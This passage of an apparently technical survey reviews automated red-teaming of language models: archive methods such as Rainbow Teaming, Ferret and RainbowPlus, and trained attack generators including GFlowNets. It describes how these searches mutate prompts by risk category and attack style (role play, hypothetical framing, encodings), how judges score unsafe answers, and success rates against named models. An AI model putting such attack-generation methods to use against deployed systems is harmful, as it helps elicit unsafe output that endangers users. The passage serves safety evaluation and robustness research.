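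Candidates from both searches should also be re-tested under the same conditions. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used new random seeds to re-test the three best reward functions from an evolutionary search and the three best from random search. All three from the evolutionary search scored lower than before, while all three from random search scored higher. Luck in the original scores could explain the decreases but not the increases, and the paper notes that the change of seeds may have contributed.

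## Archives of attacks on language models

MAP-Elites can store a candidate in its archive only if a program can classify it. A program can't measure whether a prompt relies on role play as directly as it can measure where a robot stops. Rainbow Teaming, the first method to use quality-diversity search for attacks on language models, avoids this problem by choosing the kind of prompt before writing it.

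### One round of Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan and colleagues used a grid of ten risk categories by ten attack styles, which gives 100 cells. The risk category is the subject of the harmful request, such as fraud or self-harm, and the attack style is the way of asking, such as role play or misspelling. A language model wrote the starting prompts. Each round of the search then has five steps:

1. The program picks a parent at random from the archive and, separately, a destination cell.
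2. The mutator rewrites the parent to fit the destination's risk category, then rewrites the result to fit its attack style.
3. If the new wording is too close to the parent's, the program discards the prompt.
4. The target answers the new prompt.
5. The judge compares this answer with the stored answer to the destination's elite. If the new answer is more unsafe, the new prompt becomes the elite.

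Ordinary MAP-Elites alters a candidate first and then finds out which cell it belongs to. Samvelyan and colleagues give three reasons for reversing the order. The program doesn't need a classifier to assign prompts to cells, and such a classifier could be wrong. A mutator with a free choice might also neglect entire categories. Finally, the program can concentrate on cells where it has no good attack yet. As Pala, Toh and colleagues (2025) write the rule in *Ferret*, a later version of the method, the probability of choosing cell $c$ is

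$$P(c)\propto e^{(1-F(c))/T}.$$

Here $F(c)$ is a safety classifier's estimate of the probability that the cell's current elite draws an unsafe answer, and the designer sets $T$. A cell with $F(c)=0.2$ is about four times as likely to be the destination as one with $F(c)=0.9$ when $T=0.5$, and about 1,100 times as likely when $T=0.1$.

The drawback is that a cell's label gives the kind of attack the program requested, even if the mutator wrote a different kind. If the mutator doesn't follow all of its instructions, the archive still appears to hold one attack of every kind.

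The judge compares two answers instead of giving each a score. Samvelyan and colleagues argue that language models agree with people more often when comparing answers than when scoring them, and that once a prompt reaches the maximum of a fixed scale, a better prompt can't score higher. The judge votes several times on each pair, with the answers shown in both orders. But it may prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case a cell can cycle through the three corresponding prompts without improving. A prompt that drew one unsafe answer by luck can also keep its cell, like the lucky candidates in the previous section.

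### Success rates on older models

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search three times, for 2,000 iterations each, against four small models from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 classified about 92% of the prompts in the final archives as successful against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. Larger versions of Llama 2-chat were about as vulnerable, with success rates of at least 90%. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the figures are weak evidence of how vulnerable current models are.

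To check the judges, the researchers compared their verdicts with those of human raters on 100 pairs of prompts and answers. The human raters agreed with each other 83% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with them 81% of the time, and the safety classifier Llama Guard did so 78% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were unsafe. If two judges each called a random 90% of answers unsafe, they would agree 82% of the time by chance.

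The success rate depends heavily on how specific the request is. In the main experiment, a prompt succeeded if it drew any unsafe answer or, by Llama Guard's stricter count, an unsafe answer in the cell's broad risk category. Samvelyan and colleagues also aimed the search at 100 specific behaviours from the public test set JailbreakBench. This produced 1,000 prompts, each with four chances to succeed. By Llama Guard's count, 66 succeeded, covering 41 behaviours, but only eight did by the test set's own classifier, covering seven. Rainbow Teaming did better than PAIR, which refines prompts for one goal at a time. With the same mutator and 2,000 prompts, PAIR had 14 successes on 11 behaviours by Llama Guard's count.

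A system prompt that stressed safety reduced the attacks' success rate on Llama 2-chat 7B from 92% to 51%, as judged by GPT-4, but it also made the model refuse some harmless questions. In a separate test on cybersecurity, an automatic evaluator rated every prompt in the archives a success, while human experts rated between 80% and 94% of them successful.

### Reuse, movement and near copies

Two further experiments tested whether the archive helps the search or only stores its results. In one, the program ignored the archive and wrote each new prompt from scratch. In the other, it rewrote archived prompts but never moved them to a different cell. Against Llama 2-chat 7B, the full method had a higher success rate than either variant. Old prompts are therefore useful as starting points, and more useful when the program can adapt them to a new risk or style, which is the goal switching described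 earlier for MAP-Elites.

A test with trivia questions measures the value of reuse more clearly. The search looked for questions that Llama 2-chat 7B answers wrongly, on a grid of topic, question word and length. With reuse, it filled 97% of cells with an average quality of 0.91, compared with 90% and 0.79 when it wrote questions from scratch. The questions written from scratch also overlapped more in wording, with a self-BLEU of 0.60 against 0.50. A language model that starts afresh each time probably repeats the same few ideas.

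Moving prompts between cells can also spread one successful trick across the grid. The categories overlap, so nearly the same prompt may fit several cells. The program therefore discards rewrites that are too similar to their parents. In the main experiment, it discarded about 24% of rewrites for this reason.

| | Success rate (GPT-4) | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| With the similarity filter | 92% | 0.42 |
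| Without it | 99% | 0.79 |

The search without the filter has a higher success rate, but its prompts are much more alike. A grid therefore doesn't ensure variety when the program itself assigns the labels. The filter helps, but it compares a new prompt only with its parent, so it can't detect a close match with a grandparent or with an elite in another cell.

### Training on the archive

Developers can use successful attacks as training data. Samvelyan and colleagues built 15 archives of attacks against Llama 2-chat 7B, with 1,500 prompts in total. They used 12 archives for training and kept three for testing. They used a larger Llama model to generate safe refusals to the training prompts, then fine-tuned the target model on the pairs of prompts and refusals.

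| Test of Llama 2-chat 7B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 300 test prompts, success by GPT-4's count | 92% | 0.3% |
| 300 test prompts, success by Llama Guard's count | 95% | 0.7% |
| PAIR attacks, success by Llama Guard's count | 14% | 0% |
| A new Rainbow Teaming search, final success rate | 92% | 39% |

The last row is the most informative. The model had not seen the 300 test prompts, but they came from the same grid and mutator as the training prompts, and the search had optimised them against the model before it was trained. The new search could adapt to the trained model, and it still found successful attacks for 39% of the archive. A developer who tested only on stored prompts would have greatly overestimated the improvement.

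The improvement was still substantial, and the drop in PAIR's success suggests that it extended to attacks from another method. The training had little effect on the model's other abilities. Its score fell from 22.4% to 21.9% on a mathematics test and from 41.2% to 40.5% on a general knowledge test, and its helpfulness score, as rated by another model, fell from 0.518 to 0.513. None of these scores directly measures how often the model refuses harmless requests that look suspicious. The comparison also can't separate the effect of variety from the effect of simply adding 1,200 examples of refusals.

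Samvelyan and colleagues expect that alternating between searching and training would make the model more robust. The 39% shows why one round isn't enough.

### Memory and better scoring

Rainbow Teaming discards a prompt as soon as a better one replaces it. *Ruby Teaming* (Toh, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) gave each cell a memory of its last three successful rewrites. The language model that served as mutator and judge also wrote a critique of how well each rewrite drew harmful answers in the intended category. It read these rewrites and critiques before writing a new prompt for that cell.

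Against Llama 2-chat 7B, this raised the success rate from 54% to 74%. It also spread successes more evenly over the 11 risk categories, raising the evenness score from 0.89 to 0.95, where 1 is perfectly even. That score doesn't measure variety within a category.

Storing more prompts per cell did not always raise the success rate. After 1,000 iterations, the rate was 62% with two stored prompts per cell, 65% with three and 49% with four. It is hard to see why a fourth prompt would lower the rate so much, so chance may explain part of the difference.

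The 54% for plain Rainbow Teaming is far below the original figure of more than 90% on the same target. Toh and colleagues say they could not reproduce the original results mainly because their mutator, Mistral 7B, is a tenth the size of the original one. They also counted an attack as successful only if the answer violated the cell's own risk category.

Pala and colleagues found that this stricter count made a large difference. Their method, Ferret, generates several new prompts per iteration and discards those that a classifier doesn't place in the intended risk category. It then scores the rest, and only the highest-scoring one competes for the cell. They compared it with Rainbow Teaming, with and without the category filter, using the same small mutator. The table shows success rates on Llama 2-chat 7B as judged by Llama Guard 2, which counted only violations of the intended category,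 and by GPT-4, which counted any unsafe answer.

| Search | Llama Guard 2 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% |
| Rainbow Teaming with category filter | 89% | 81% |
| Ferret, choosing by Llama Guard 2's score | 100% | 78% |
| Ferret, choosing by a trained reward model | 95% | 95% |

In the first row, most prompts drew unsafe answers, but about half of the answers didn't violate the category on the cell's label. The small mutator had often written a prompt of the wrong kind, and the method chose the prompt's cell in advance without checking whether the result belonged there.

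The published abstract of Ferret reports a success rate of 95%. That is 46 points above Rainbow Teaming when Llama Guard 2 judges the attacks, but the category filter alone accounts for 40 of those points. On Llama 3-Instruct 8B, the filter accounts for 32 of the 34 points gained. When GPT-4 judges the attacks, Ferret scores slightly below plain Rainbow Teaming on Llama 3-Instruct 8B and only slightly above it on the other model. Ferret therefore helps mostly by putting attacks in the right cells rather than by finding many more of them.

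The third row shows the risk of using one classifier for both search and evaluation. When Ferret chose prompts by Llama Guard 2's score, Llama Guard 2 rated all of them successful, but GPT-4 rated only 78% successful. The two judges agreed more closely when Ferret used the reward model, which Pala and colleagues trained on 24,000 ranked pairs of prompts.

Ferret also needed less time to reach a 90% success rate as measured by Llama Guard 2, taking 299 minutes compared with 352 for Rainbow Teaming with the filter.

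### Several prompts per cell

A grid of 100 cells with one elite each can return at most 100 prompts. *RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) removes this limit. It generates many new prompts per iteration and stores every one to which a judge assigns a probability above 0.6 of being unsafe. Because each prompt gets its own score, the program doesn't have to compare it with everything already in the cell.

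A cell can hold more than one prompt, so a false success takes up space but doesn't keep real ones out. However, false successes accumulate. Among stored prompts targeting Ministral 8B, a larger classifier from the same family as the search judge rejected roughly one in eight.

Dang and colleagues tested four models of seven to nine billion parameters, each with six sets of starting prompts. Against Ministral 8B with one of these sets, they report a success rate of 95.55%, compared with 54.36% for Rainbow Teaming. They also report an average of 10,418 stored prompts for this model, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. The 95.55% counts only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell, and the success rate for all stored prompts was 87.39%.

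RainbowPlus generated 20 candidate prompts in each of its 1,000 iterations, whereas the original Rainbow Teaming loop generates one, so part of its advantage may come from testing more prompts. RainbowPlus was faster than Rainbow Teaming on two of the models but slower on the other two. On Gemma 2 9B, for example, it took 8.4 hours, compared with 1.2 hours for Rainbow Teaming.

It is also unclear whether the 10,418 prompts in the 100 cells represent thousands of different attacks or a few attacks worded in many ways. Dang and colleagues measured variety with self-BLEU, which is slow to compute on large sets, so they used only the best prompt from each cell. On that measure, RainbowPlus scored about the same as Rainbow Teaming on three of the four models and slightly lower on Gemma.

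A second experiment compared RainbowPlus with nine other methods at eliciting 400 harmful behaviours from each of 12 models. RainbowPlus succeeded on 81.1% on average, ahead of 77.2% for AutoDAN-Turbo, the best of the other methods. Nearly all of this lead comes from Llama 2 7B Chat, where RainbowPlus succeeded on 79.0% and AutoDAN-Turbo on 36.3%. On the other 11 models, they averaged 81.3% and 80.9%.

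The average also hides a large gap between types of model. RainbowPlus succeeded on about 94% of behaviours for the ten models with public weights, but on 29% for GPT-4o mini and only 6% for GPT-4.1 Nano, compared with 20.5% for AutoDAN-Turbo on that last model. Archive methods that do well on small public models may therefore do much worse on commercial ones.

Other researchers have kept the grid but changed what they store in it or how they generate new candidates. *RedTWIZ* (2025) stores whole conversations in a 10-by-10 grid and scores them mainly on whether the target writes malicious code. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) has the mutator write from the viewpoints of both security experts and ordinary users to widen the range of strategies. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) aims for varied attack generators instead of individual prompts.

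### Evolving strategies instead of wording

*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) evolves a short description of an attack instead of its text. The description names a strategy, an optional second strategy, a way of encoding the text and a persona. A program uses fixed templates to turn the description into a prompt. Mutation changes an item in the description, so the label always matches the template, and no mutator can misinterpret its instructions.

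The grid has 216 cells, one for each combination of six strategies, six encodings and six ranges of prompt length. Each search ran for up to 30 generations with a population of 30. The searches filled 36 cells, or 16.7%, and found hardly any new ones after about generation 20. Mitra takes this as a sign that the budget was large enough for this small search space. The other 180 cells may still contain successful attacks, but many may be impossible to fill because the strategy and encoding largely determine how long a templated prompt is.

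Two of the six strategies reached a score of 0.8 out of 1 on GPT-4o mini, and two did on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only one strategy did so on both. All six reached 1.0 on Devstral-small-2, a coding model without dedicated safety training, while none scored above 0.4 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Separate scores for each strategy are more useful to a developer than one overall success rate because they show which kinds of attack need attention.

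These scores are crude. The judge looks for typical refusal phrases and gives 0.4 to ambiguous answers. After checking 50 answers by hand, Mitra estimated that the judge misclassified about 12%. Every attack also contained the same vague placeholder request, so a high score shows that the model didn't refuse, not that it gave dangerous information.

The flat result for Claude is partly due to the method. When every strategy scores 0.4, the search cannot rank them or improve step by step. Mitra explicitly does not claim that Claude would withstand a larger search. A judge with a finer scale might find differences between the ambiguous answers that the search could use to select strategies.

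### Failures that nobody has named

A grid directs the search only towards combinations that its designer has listed. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge fixed categories as a limitation, as do Dang and colleagues. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) classes Rainbow Teaming among the methods that don't discover new attacks. The mutator can still choose any wording within a cell, so it may find a trick that nobody had listed. But the trick would have no cell of its own, so the archive wouldn't show that it was new.

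An alternative is to group prompts by similarity as they appear. Shelar and Desell (2026) tested this in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*. Their program chooses parents from groups of similar prompts, called *species*. If a species stops improving, the program stops using it, temporarily or permanently, and shifts its effort to others.

They compared two measures of similarity, one based on embeddings and the other on a model that estimates whether each prompt logically implies the other. They combined each measure with two rules for grouping prompts into species. Under the *leader* rule, a prompt joins a species if it is close enough to that species' best member. Under the *chain* rule, a prompt can join if enough existing members are close to it, so a species can grow through intermediate prompts until some of its members have little in common.

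They first applied these rules to 3,139 prompts from earlier searches. With embeddings and the chain rule, 1.7% of the grouped prompts were in a species on a different topic. With implication and the chain rule, 80.6% were, because one species contained 96% of all grouped prompts. The leader rule reduced these shares to 0.14% for embeddings and 6.6% for implication. Designers therefore still influence the results without a grid. Their choice of similarity measure and grouping rule determines what counts as a kind of attack, just as a list of categories does, but less visibly.

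Next, they ran ten searches of 2,000 evaluations with each combination, and ten with no species. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, and the score came from OpenAI's moderation classifier.

| Similarity | Grouping rule | Median number of species | Median score of the 50 best prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Leader | 89 | 0.69 |
| Embeddings | Chain | 55 | 0.80 |
| Implication | Leader | 60.5 | 0.63 |
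| Implication | Chain | 2 | 0.80 |
| No species | | | 0.60 |

The chain rule looks better, but the evidence is weak. With embeddings, its estimated advantage was 0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.22. With implication, the interval ran from just below zero to 0.32. The two rules also kept different prompts as possible parents, so the grouping may not explain the difference.

The number of species was a poor predictor of both quality and variety. A population with two species had the same median score as one with 55, and the best prompts became more alike during the search in every combination. But the population with two species covered far fewer topics. Its 70 highest-scoring ungrouped prompts came from seven starting topics, with 34 from a single topic. With embeddings and the chain rule, the 21 highest-scoring species covered 20 topics.

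These results don't show that a search without a grid finds failures that nobody has named. Shelar and Desell removed the list of categories from the archive, but similar lists still shaped the starting prompts and the score. They started from 50 requests in published collections of harmful questions and measured coverage by tracing prompts back to those requests. The score came from one category of the moderation classifier, so the search could reward only harms that the classifier already puts in that category.

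A search that uses a grid returns to neglected cells, whereas one that groups prompts into species by similarity can lose a species. But grouping by similarity can also keep a cluster that fits no known category, which a person could then inspect. A developer could combine the two by using a grid for known risks and separately storing successful prompts that a classifier cannot confidently label. None of the experiments above tested this combination.

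### Full archives and empty cells

When every cell holds a successful prompt, the target has failed at least once under every listed label. If the labels and judgements are correct, this is strong evidence that its protection has gaps across the whole grid. A full grid doesn't show how often ordinary users would meet these failures, because the search keeps its best attacks and discards the rest. It also doesn't show how many separate weaknesses the model has. The experiment without a similarity filter had a 99% success rate, but its prompts were much more alike, so one fix might stop many of them.

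An archive is also specific to its target. When Samvelyan and colleagues tried each archive on models other than the one it came from, the success rate was about half as high on average, but it varied widely between pairs of models. Prompts from the Llama 3 archives succeeded 82% of the time on Mistral 7B, while prompts from the Mistral archives succeeded only 10% of the time on Llama 3. A developer can therefore learn little about a well-protected model from attacks found on a weak one.

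An empty cell, or one without a successful prompt, is much weaker evidence. Suppose the program has tried 20 prompts in a cell and all have failed. If each attempt were independent and had a 14% chance of success, all 20 would still fail about 5% of the time. In practice, the attempts aren't independent because they come from the same mutator and often from related parents, so 20 failures are even weaker evidence.

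In experiments on Llama 2-chat 7B, Toh and colleagues found no successful prompts in one of the 11 risk categories, with or without memory. Pala and colleagues also found none there when they reran Rainbow Teaming with the same small mutator. When they added the category filter, the success rate in that category rose to 80% against the same target. GPT-4 had judged all the earlier answers in that category unsafe, which suggests that the prompts were effective but belonged under other labels. A developer who took the zero as a sign of safety would have misjudged both the target and the search.

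## Attack generators trained to vary their output

The archive methods described so far improve their stored prompts but not the mutator that writes them. Kwon and colleagues argue that such searches often have trouble finding strong attacks because they depend on how well a fixed language model follows instructions. The alternative is to train the model that writes the attacks, usually by reinforcement learning. After each round of attacks, the training program adjusts the generator's weights to make prompts like the successful ones more likely. The trained generator can write as many new prompts as the tester wants.

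However, a generator has no cells to protect weaker kinds of attack, so training can nearly eliminate a whole kind from its output.

### Reward for success alone

Tava set out to reproduce a loss of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported earlier. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, and the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini. For each update, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests. A success earned a reward of 1 and a failure 0. The program then compared each reward $r_i$ with the other rewards for the same request:

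$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training makes attacks with a positive $A_i$ more likely and attacks with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If only one of the 16 attacks succeeds, its $A_i$ is nearly 4, while if eight succeed, each has an $A_i$ of about 1. The formula does not depend on how the attacks differ, so eight successes with the same trick get the same $A_i$ values as eight with different tricks.

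In each of the three runs, the program updated the attacker 24 times. After every second update, it also trained the target to refuse attacks that had worked. To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 requests it had not trained on. The spread is the average embedding distance between attacks for the same request, divided by the untrained attacker's average, so a spread of 1 means no change.

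| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread after one or two updates | 1.41 | 1.66 | 1.01 |
| Spread at the end | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Spread at the end, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success at the end | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Share of hypothetical framing among the last successes | 79% | 63% | 32% |

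The success rates are for the original target, so they don't depend on how well the trained target had learned to refuse. In run 1, the spread stayed above its starting value for eight updates, so anyone who had stopped there would have concluded that training makes attacks more varied.

The attacks also became more alike within each kind. Runs 1 and 3 lost the same share of their spread, even though most of the last successes in run 1 presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical case, while run 3 still used four kinds of attack regularly. A kind of attack can also lose share without disappearing. Counting all runs together, requests for the content in another form, such as a translation or a list, fell from 53% of successes in the first three updates to 16% in the last three. The number of these successes still rose from about 290 to about 880, because there were ten times as many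 successes overall by then.

The evidence covers only 26 requests and relies on one embedding model. Part of the decline in spread occurred because the attacks grew longer, and longer attacks tend to have smaller embedding distances. Tava stopped training, partly because of the budget, after seeing that the spread had clearly fallen in all three runs. Stopping at that point makes the final figures look more certain than they are.

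### What causes the narrowing

A target that learns to refuse might narrow the attacker's range by closing off one kind of attack after another. Tava (2026) tested this in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* with three new runs. One repeated the earlier procedure, one left the target unchanged, and one halved the attacker's learning rate, which makes each update smaller.

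| Run | Spread after 12 updates | Success after 12 | Spread after 24 | Success after 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target trained too | 0.89 | 50% | 0.55 | 84% |
| Target unchanged | 0.50 | 61% | 0.52 | 67% |
| Target trained, half learning rate | 1.00 | 16% | 0.71 | 53% |

The attacks became less varied even when the target never changed, and did so sooner than with a changing target. Halving the learning rate kept them varied for longer, but mainly because the attacker also took longer to succeed. At success rates between 40% and 50%, the average spread was 0.75 with the halved learning rate and 0.93 with the full one.

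Tava's explanation is that some attacks succeed slightly more often from the start and training amplifies the difference. In all 72 updates of the three earlier runs, successful attacks were more similar to each other than attacks were overall. In the new runs, an attack whose closest match from the previous update had succeeded was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than one whose closest match had failed.

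Late in the first new run, 83% to 88% of attacks began with the same four words. Attacks with this opening succeeded 62% of the time and other attacks 52%, so the attacker had mostly stopped using alternatives that worked almost as well. The result resembles tournament selection, where a candidate needs only a small lead to take over a population.

Each setting had only one run. The first two runs used identical settings until the target's first update, and by then their spreads already differed by 0.16. Tava also never changed the reward, so the evidence that the reward causes the narrowing is indirect.

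### A bonus for being different

Suppose a generator can write only three attacks, A, B and C, with rewards of 5, 4 and 1. If training maximises only the reward, the generator ends up writing A every time.

One remedy is a bonus for novelty. If the generator has written only A so far and an unfamiliar attack earns a bonus of 2, B scores 6 and overtakes A. As B becomes common, its bonus shrinks and A can return. C overtakes A only if the bonus exceeds 4, and the program is then rewarding a weak attack mainly for being unusual.

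In 2024, Hong and colleagues used a novelty bonus in their curiosity-driven red-teaming method. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* traces the idea to novelty search and reports that the method measures novelty by word overlap and embedding distance. Beutel and colleagues reward attacks that differ from past attempts, according to Tava. In both methods, what counts as novel changes as the generator changes.

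Padmakumar and colleagues instead rewarded attacks for differing from a fixed set written by the untrained model. A generator could in principle earn this bonus by writing nearly identical attacks that are all far from the fixed set. In one setting, the bonus slightly reduced success on the goals used in training, but raised success on new goals and made the successful attacks more varied than those of the untrained model. In the setting that had worked best without a bonus, adding it made training collapse, and the generator rarely succeeded. The researchers suspect that further tuning could solve this.

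### Sampling in proportion to reward

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, changes the aim of training instead of adding a bonus. The generator should write each possible text $y$ with a probability proportional to its reward $R(y)$:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{R(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z=\sum_{y'}R(y')$$

In the example, $Z=5+4+1=10$.

| Attack | Reward | Probability when maximising reward | Probability with a GFlowNet |
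|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100% | 50% |
| B | 4 | 0% | 40% |
| C | 1 | 0% | 10% |

The average reward falls from 5 to 4.2, but a tester who draws 20 attacks can expect ten of A, eight of B and two of C. A designer who wants fewer weak attacks can raise the rewards to a power greater than 1. Squaring them changes the probabilities to about 60% for A, 38% for B and 2% for C.

A GFlowNet is trained to sample individual texts, rather than kinds of attack, in proportion to their reward. If one strategy has 100 possible wordings with a reward of 4 each and another has five wordings with a reward of 5 each, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would use the first strategy 94% of the time. It can therefore neglect an effective strategy that has few wordings.

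Lee and colleagues were the first to use GFlowNets for red-teaming. Training them is difficult because nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts. The usual method learns an estimate of $Z$ along with the generator, and a poor estimate can make the generator collapse onto a few attacks. Kwon and colleagues avoid the estimate by comparing two texts at a time. Their method, Stable-GFlowNet, minimises

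$$\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}-\log\frac{R(y_1)}{R(y_2)}\right]^2.$$

$Z$ would appear in both probabilities, so it cancels. If the generator currently writes A 20 times as often as C, the loss is $(\ln 20-\ln 5)^2\approx 1.9$, and it reaches zero when A is five times as likely as C. Kwon and colleagues prove that if all rewards are positive and the generator can produce every text, the average loss is zero only when every text has its intended probability. The proof doesn't establish how close real training gets to this point.

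Their own tests suggest that the rule against gibberish contributes at least as much as the new formula. The table shows how many different attacks each version found.

| Reward | Usual GFlowNet training | Training on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Score multiplied by the text's probability under a reference model | 14 | 20 |
| Score, with no reward for texts that contain very improbable words | 67 | 108 |

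With the judge's score alone, both versions drifted into gibberish and found nothing. Ignoring pairs with nearly equal scores raised the best result further, from 108 to 121.

### Several generators and one archive

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) trains four generators, which specialise in different attack styles, to produce specified kinds of attack. The kinds form a grid of 14 risk categories and 11 attack styles, or 154 cells. At each step, the program prompts a generator for an attack in a particular cell. The reward is the product of the probabilities that the answer is unsafe, that it falls into the requested risk category, and that the prompt has the requested style.

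For instance, an attack with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the last for style, scores their product, 0.36. If the style probability were 1, the attack would score 0.72. Unlike Rainbow Teaming, this method therefore penalises prompts of the wrong kind.

The program also stores attacks in an archive with several places per cell. About half of the training steps use a stored attack instead of a new one, so a generator keeps training on kinds of attack that it has stopped writing. Every 400 steps, the program reassigns the styles by giving each generator in turn the remaining style that it writes most often.

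The final comparison placed every method's prompts in a grid that kept the most harmful prompt in each cell. The table gives the QD-score (maximum 154), followed by coverage.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 32, 40% | 53, 66% | 60, 46% |
| Ruby Teaming | 46, 58% | 75, 82% | 65, 54% |
| Generator before reinforcement learning | 52, 60% | 52, 69% | 80, 73% |
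| Trained for success alone | 64, 58% | 64, 58% | 81, 68% |
| GFlowNet | 80, 74% | 77, 75% | 101, 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 102, 96% | 94, 98% | 130, 98% |

Training for success alone raised the QD-score but lowered coverage on all three targets, which is further evidence of narrowing. The GFlowNet raised both. The specialised generators did better still, mainly because they filled more cells. On Llama, their average quality per filled cell was about 0.69, nearly the same as the GFlowNet's 0.70.

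Some of this advantage comes from the choice of measure, since only the specialised generators were rewarded for filling those cells. A cell also counts as filled even if its attack fails. But the specialised generators still scored higher when another model relabelled the styles, with QD-scores of 96, 92 and 117, against 72, 74 and 92 for the GFlowNet.

### Generators against archives

In the same table, the trained generators do better than the archives, but they also started from better examples, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of those examples. Rainbow Teaming and Ruby Teaming began with the original collection of prompts, which covered 11% to 13% of cells. The generators first learned from a version that PAIR had improved, which covered 32% to 37%. On Llama, the generator already covered as many cells as Ruby Teaming's final archive, and more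 than Rainbow Teaming's, before any reinforcement learning.

Kwon and colleagues tested 1,024 prompts from each method on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small target model. To count unique attacks, they grouped successful prompts with similar embeddings and counted the groups. The figures are averages of three trials, and the last column divides the number of successes by the number of unique attacks.

| Method | Success rate | Unique attacks | Successes per unique attack |
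|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for success alone | 92% | 3.0 | 313 |
| With a novelty bonus | 37% | 4.0 | 94 |
| Earlier GFlowNet | 94% | 17.7 | 54 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66% | 33.0 | 21 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134.0 | 7 |

Rainbow Teaming found almost twice as many unique attacks as the earlier GFlowNet, despite its lower success rate. Whether a trained generator produces more variety than an archive therefore depends on how the generator was trained. The novelty bonus cut the number of successes by more than half and added almost no variety, though this result comes from a rerun by the developers of a competing method.

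The comparison somewhat disadvantages Rainbow Teaming. Kwon and colleagues had to combine several of its runs to get 1,024 prompts, and every run fills the same cells, so some repetition is likely. Comparing equal numbers of final prompts also doesn't ensure that each method had the same search budget.

Kwon and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on how the prompts are grouped. They trained copies of the target to refuse one method's attacks, then attacked them with another method. Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 83% of the time against the copy trained on Rainbow Teaming's attacks, while Rainbow Teaming succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's. This is strong evidence that Stable-GFlowNet's attacks cover more of this target's weaknesses, although a copy that refused every request would also resist the attacks.

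The lead shrinks on targets the generator did not train against. Stable-GFlowNet's prompts contained 35 unique attacks that worked on Gemma 3 4B, compared with 31 for Rainbow Teaming. On gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 90 and 69. Many of the distinct attacks on the original target therefore exploited weaknesses specific to that model.

Training can also require many more responses from the target. Each of Tava's runs used 36,864 training attacks, whereas Samvelyan and colleagues ran Rainbow Teaming for 2,000 iterations. A developer who can collect this many responses should save the successful attacks during training. Tava's first three runs produced about 28,000 successful attacks, including many attacks of kinds that later became less common. Sorting them into an archive would preserve those kinds even if the final generator no longer produced them.

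### When success and variety rise together

In the experiments by Padmakumar and colleagues, the trained generators with higher success rates also produced more varied successful attacks. Their best generator, based on Qwen3-8B, succeeded 85% of the time on the goals used in training, up from 34% before training. On new goals, its success rate rose from 21% to 29%.

This result contradicts Tava less directly than it seems to, because Tava compared each attacker with its untrained version, while Padmakumar and colleagues found their trend by comparing trained generators with each other. When they included the untrained model, its successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained generators. Training for success therefore reduced variety in both studies, but much less in Padmakumar and colleagues' study.

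The instructions probably explain much of the difference in size. Tava's attacker received only the harmful request and some context, and had to choose a strategy itself. Padmakumar and colleagues had another model write up to 100 examples of each goal and 20 ways to disguise a request, and each instruction paired one example with one disguise. A generator that follows such instructions will write varied attacks even if it always writes the same kind of attack for a given pair. In Padmakumar and colleagues' early experiments, which used a single goal and a simple detector as the judge, the attacks were less complex and exploited flaws in the detector more often.

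The two studies also measured different sets of attacks. Tava included failed attacks, whereas Padmakumar and colleagues included only successful ones. Successful attacks tend to be more similar to each other even at the start of training, so their variety has less room to fall.

Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, report that their generator succeeded 8% of the time after learning to imitate a collection of attacks. After GFlowNet training and a further round of imitating its own best attacks, it succeeded 79% of the time, and the average similarity between its attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54. One would hope for both improvements from sampling in proportion to reward, but this is a single comparison, and it doesn't separate the effect of GFlowNet training from that of the further imitation. They also averaged similarity over all attacks, so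 the added variety may come from a wider range of requests rather than more ways of making each one.

Varying the instructions is the simplest of these remedies for a tester because it leaves the reward unchanged. But like a grid, it covers only what a person or another model has already listed.

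## Finding varied failures in game and robot policies

A policy that plays football or controls a robot acts hundreds of times before a tester can tell whether it has failed. The tester therefore searches for starting situations, such as player positions, or for opponents. The program runs the policy with each candidate and scores the candidate by how badly the policy does. The descriptor records a feature of the situation or how the policy behaved in it.

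A search for situations where a policy does badly needs a careful definition of "badly". A search for football positions from which a team concedes a goal would fill its archive with hopeless ones, such as an opposing striker with the ball and no defender nearby. A perfect team would often concede from there too, so conceding there doesn't show that the team made a mistake.

### Positions on a football pitch

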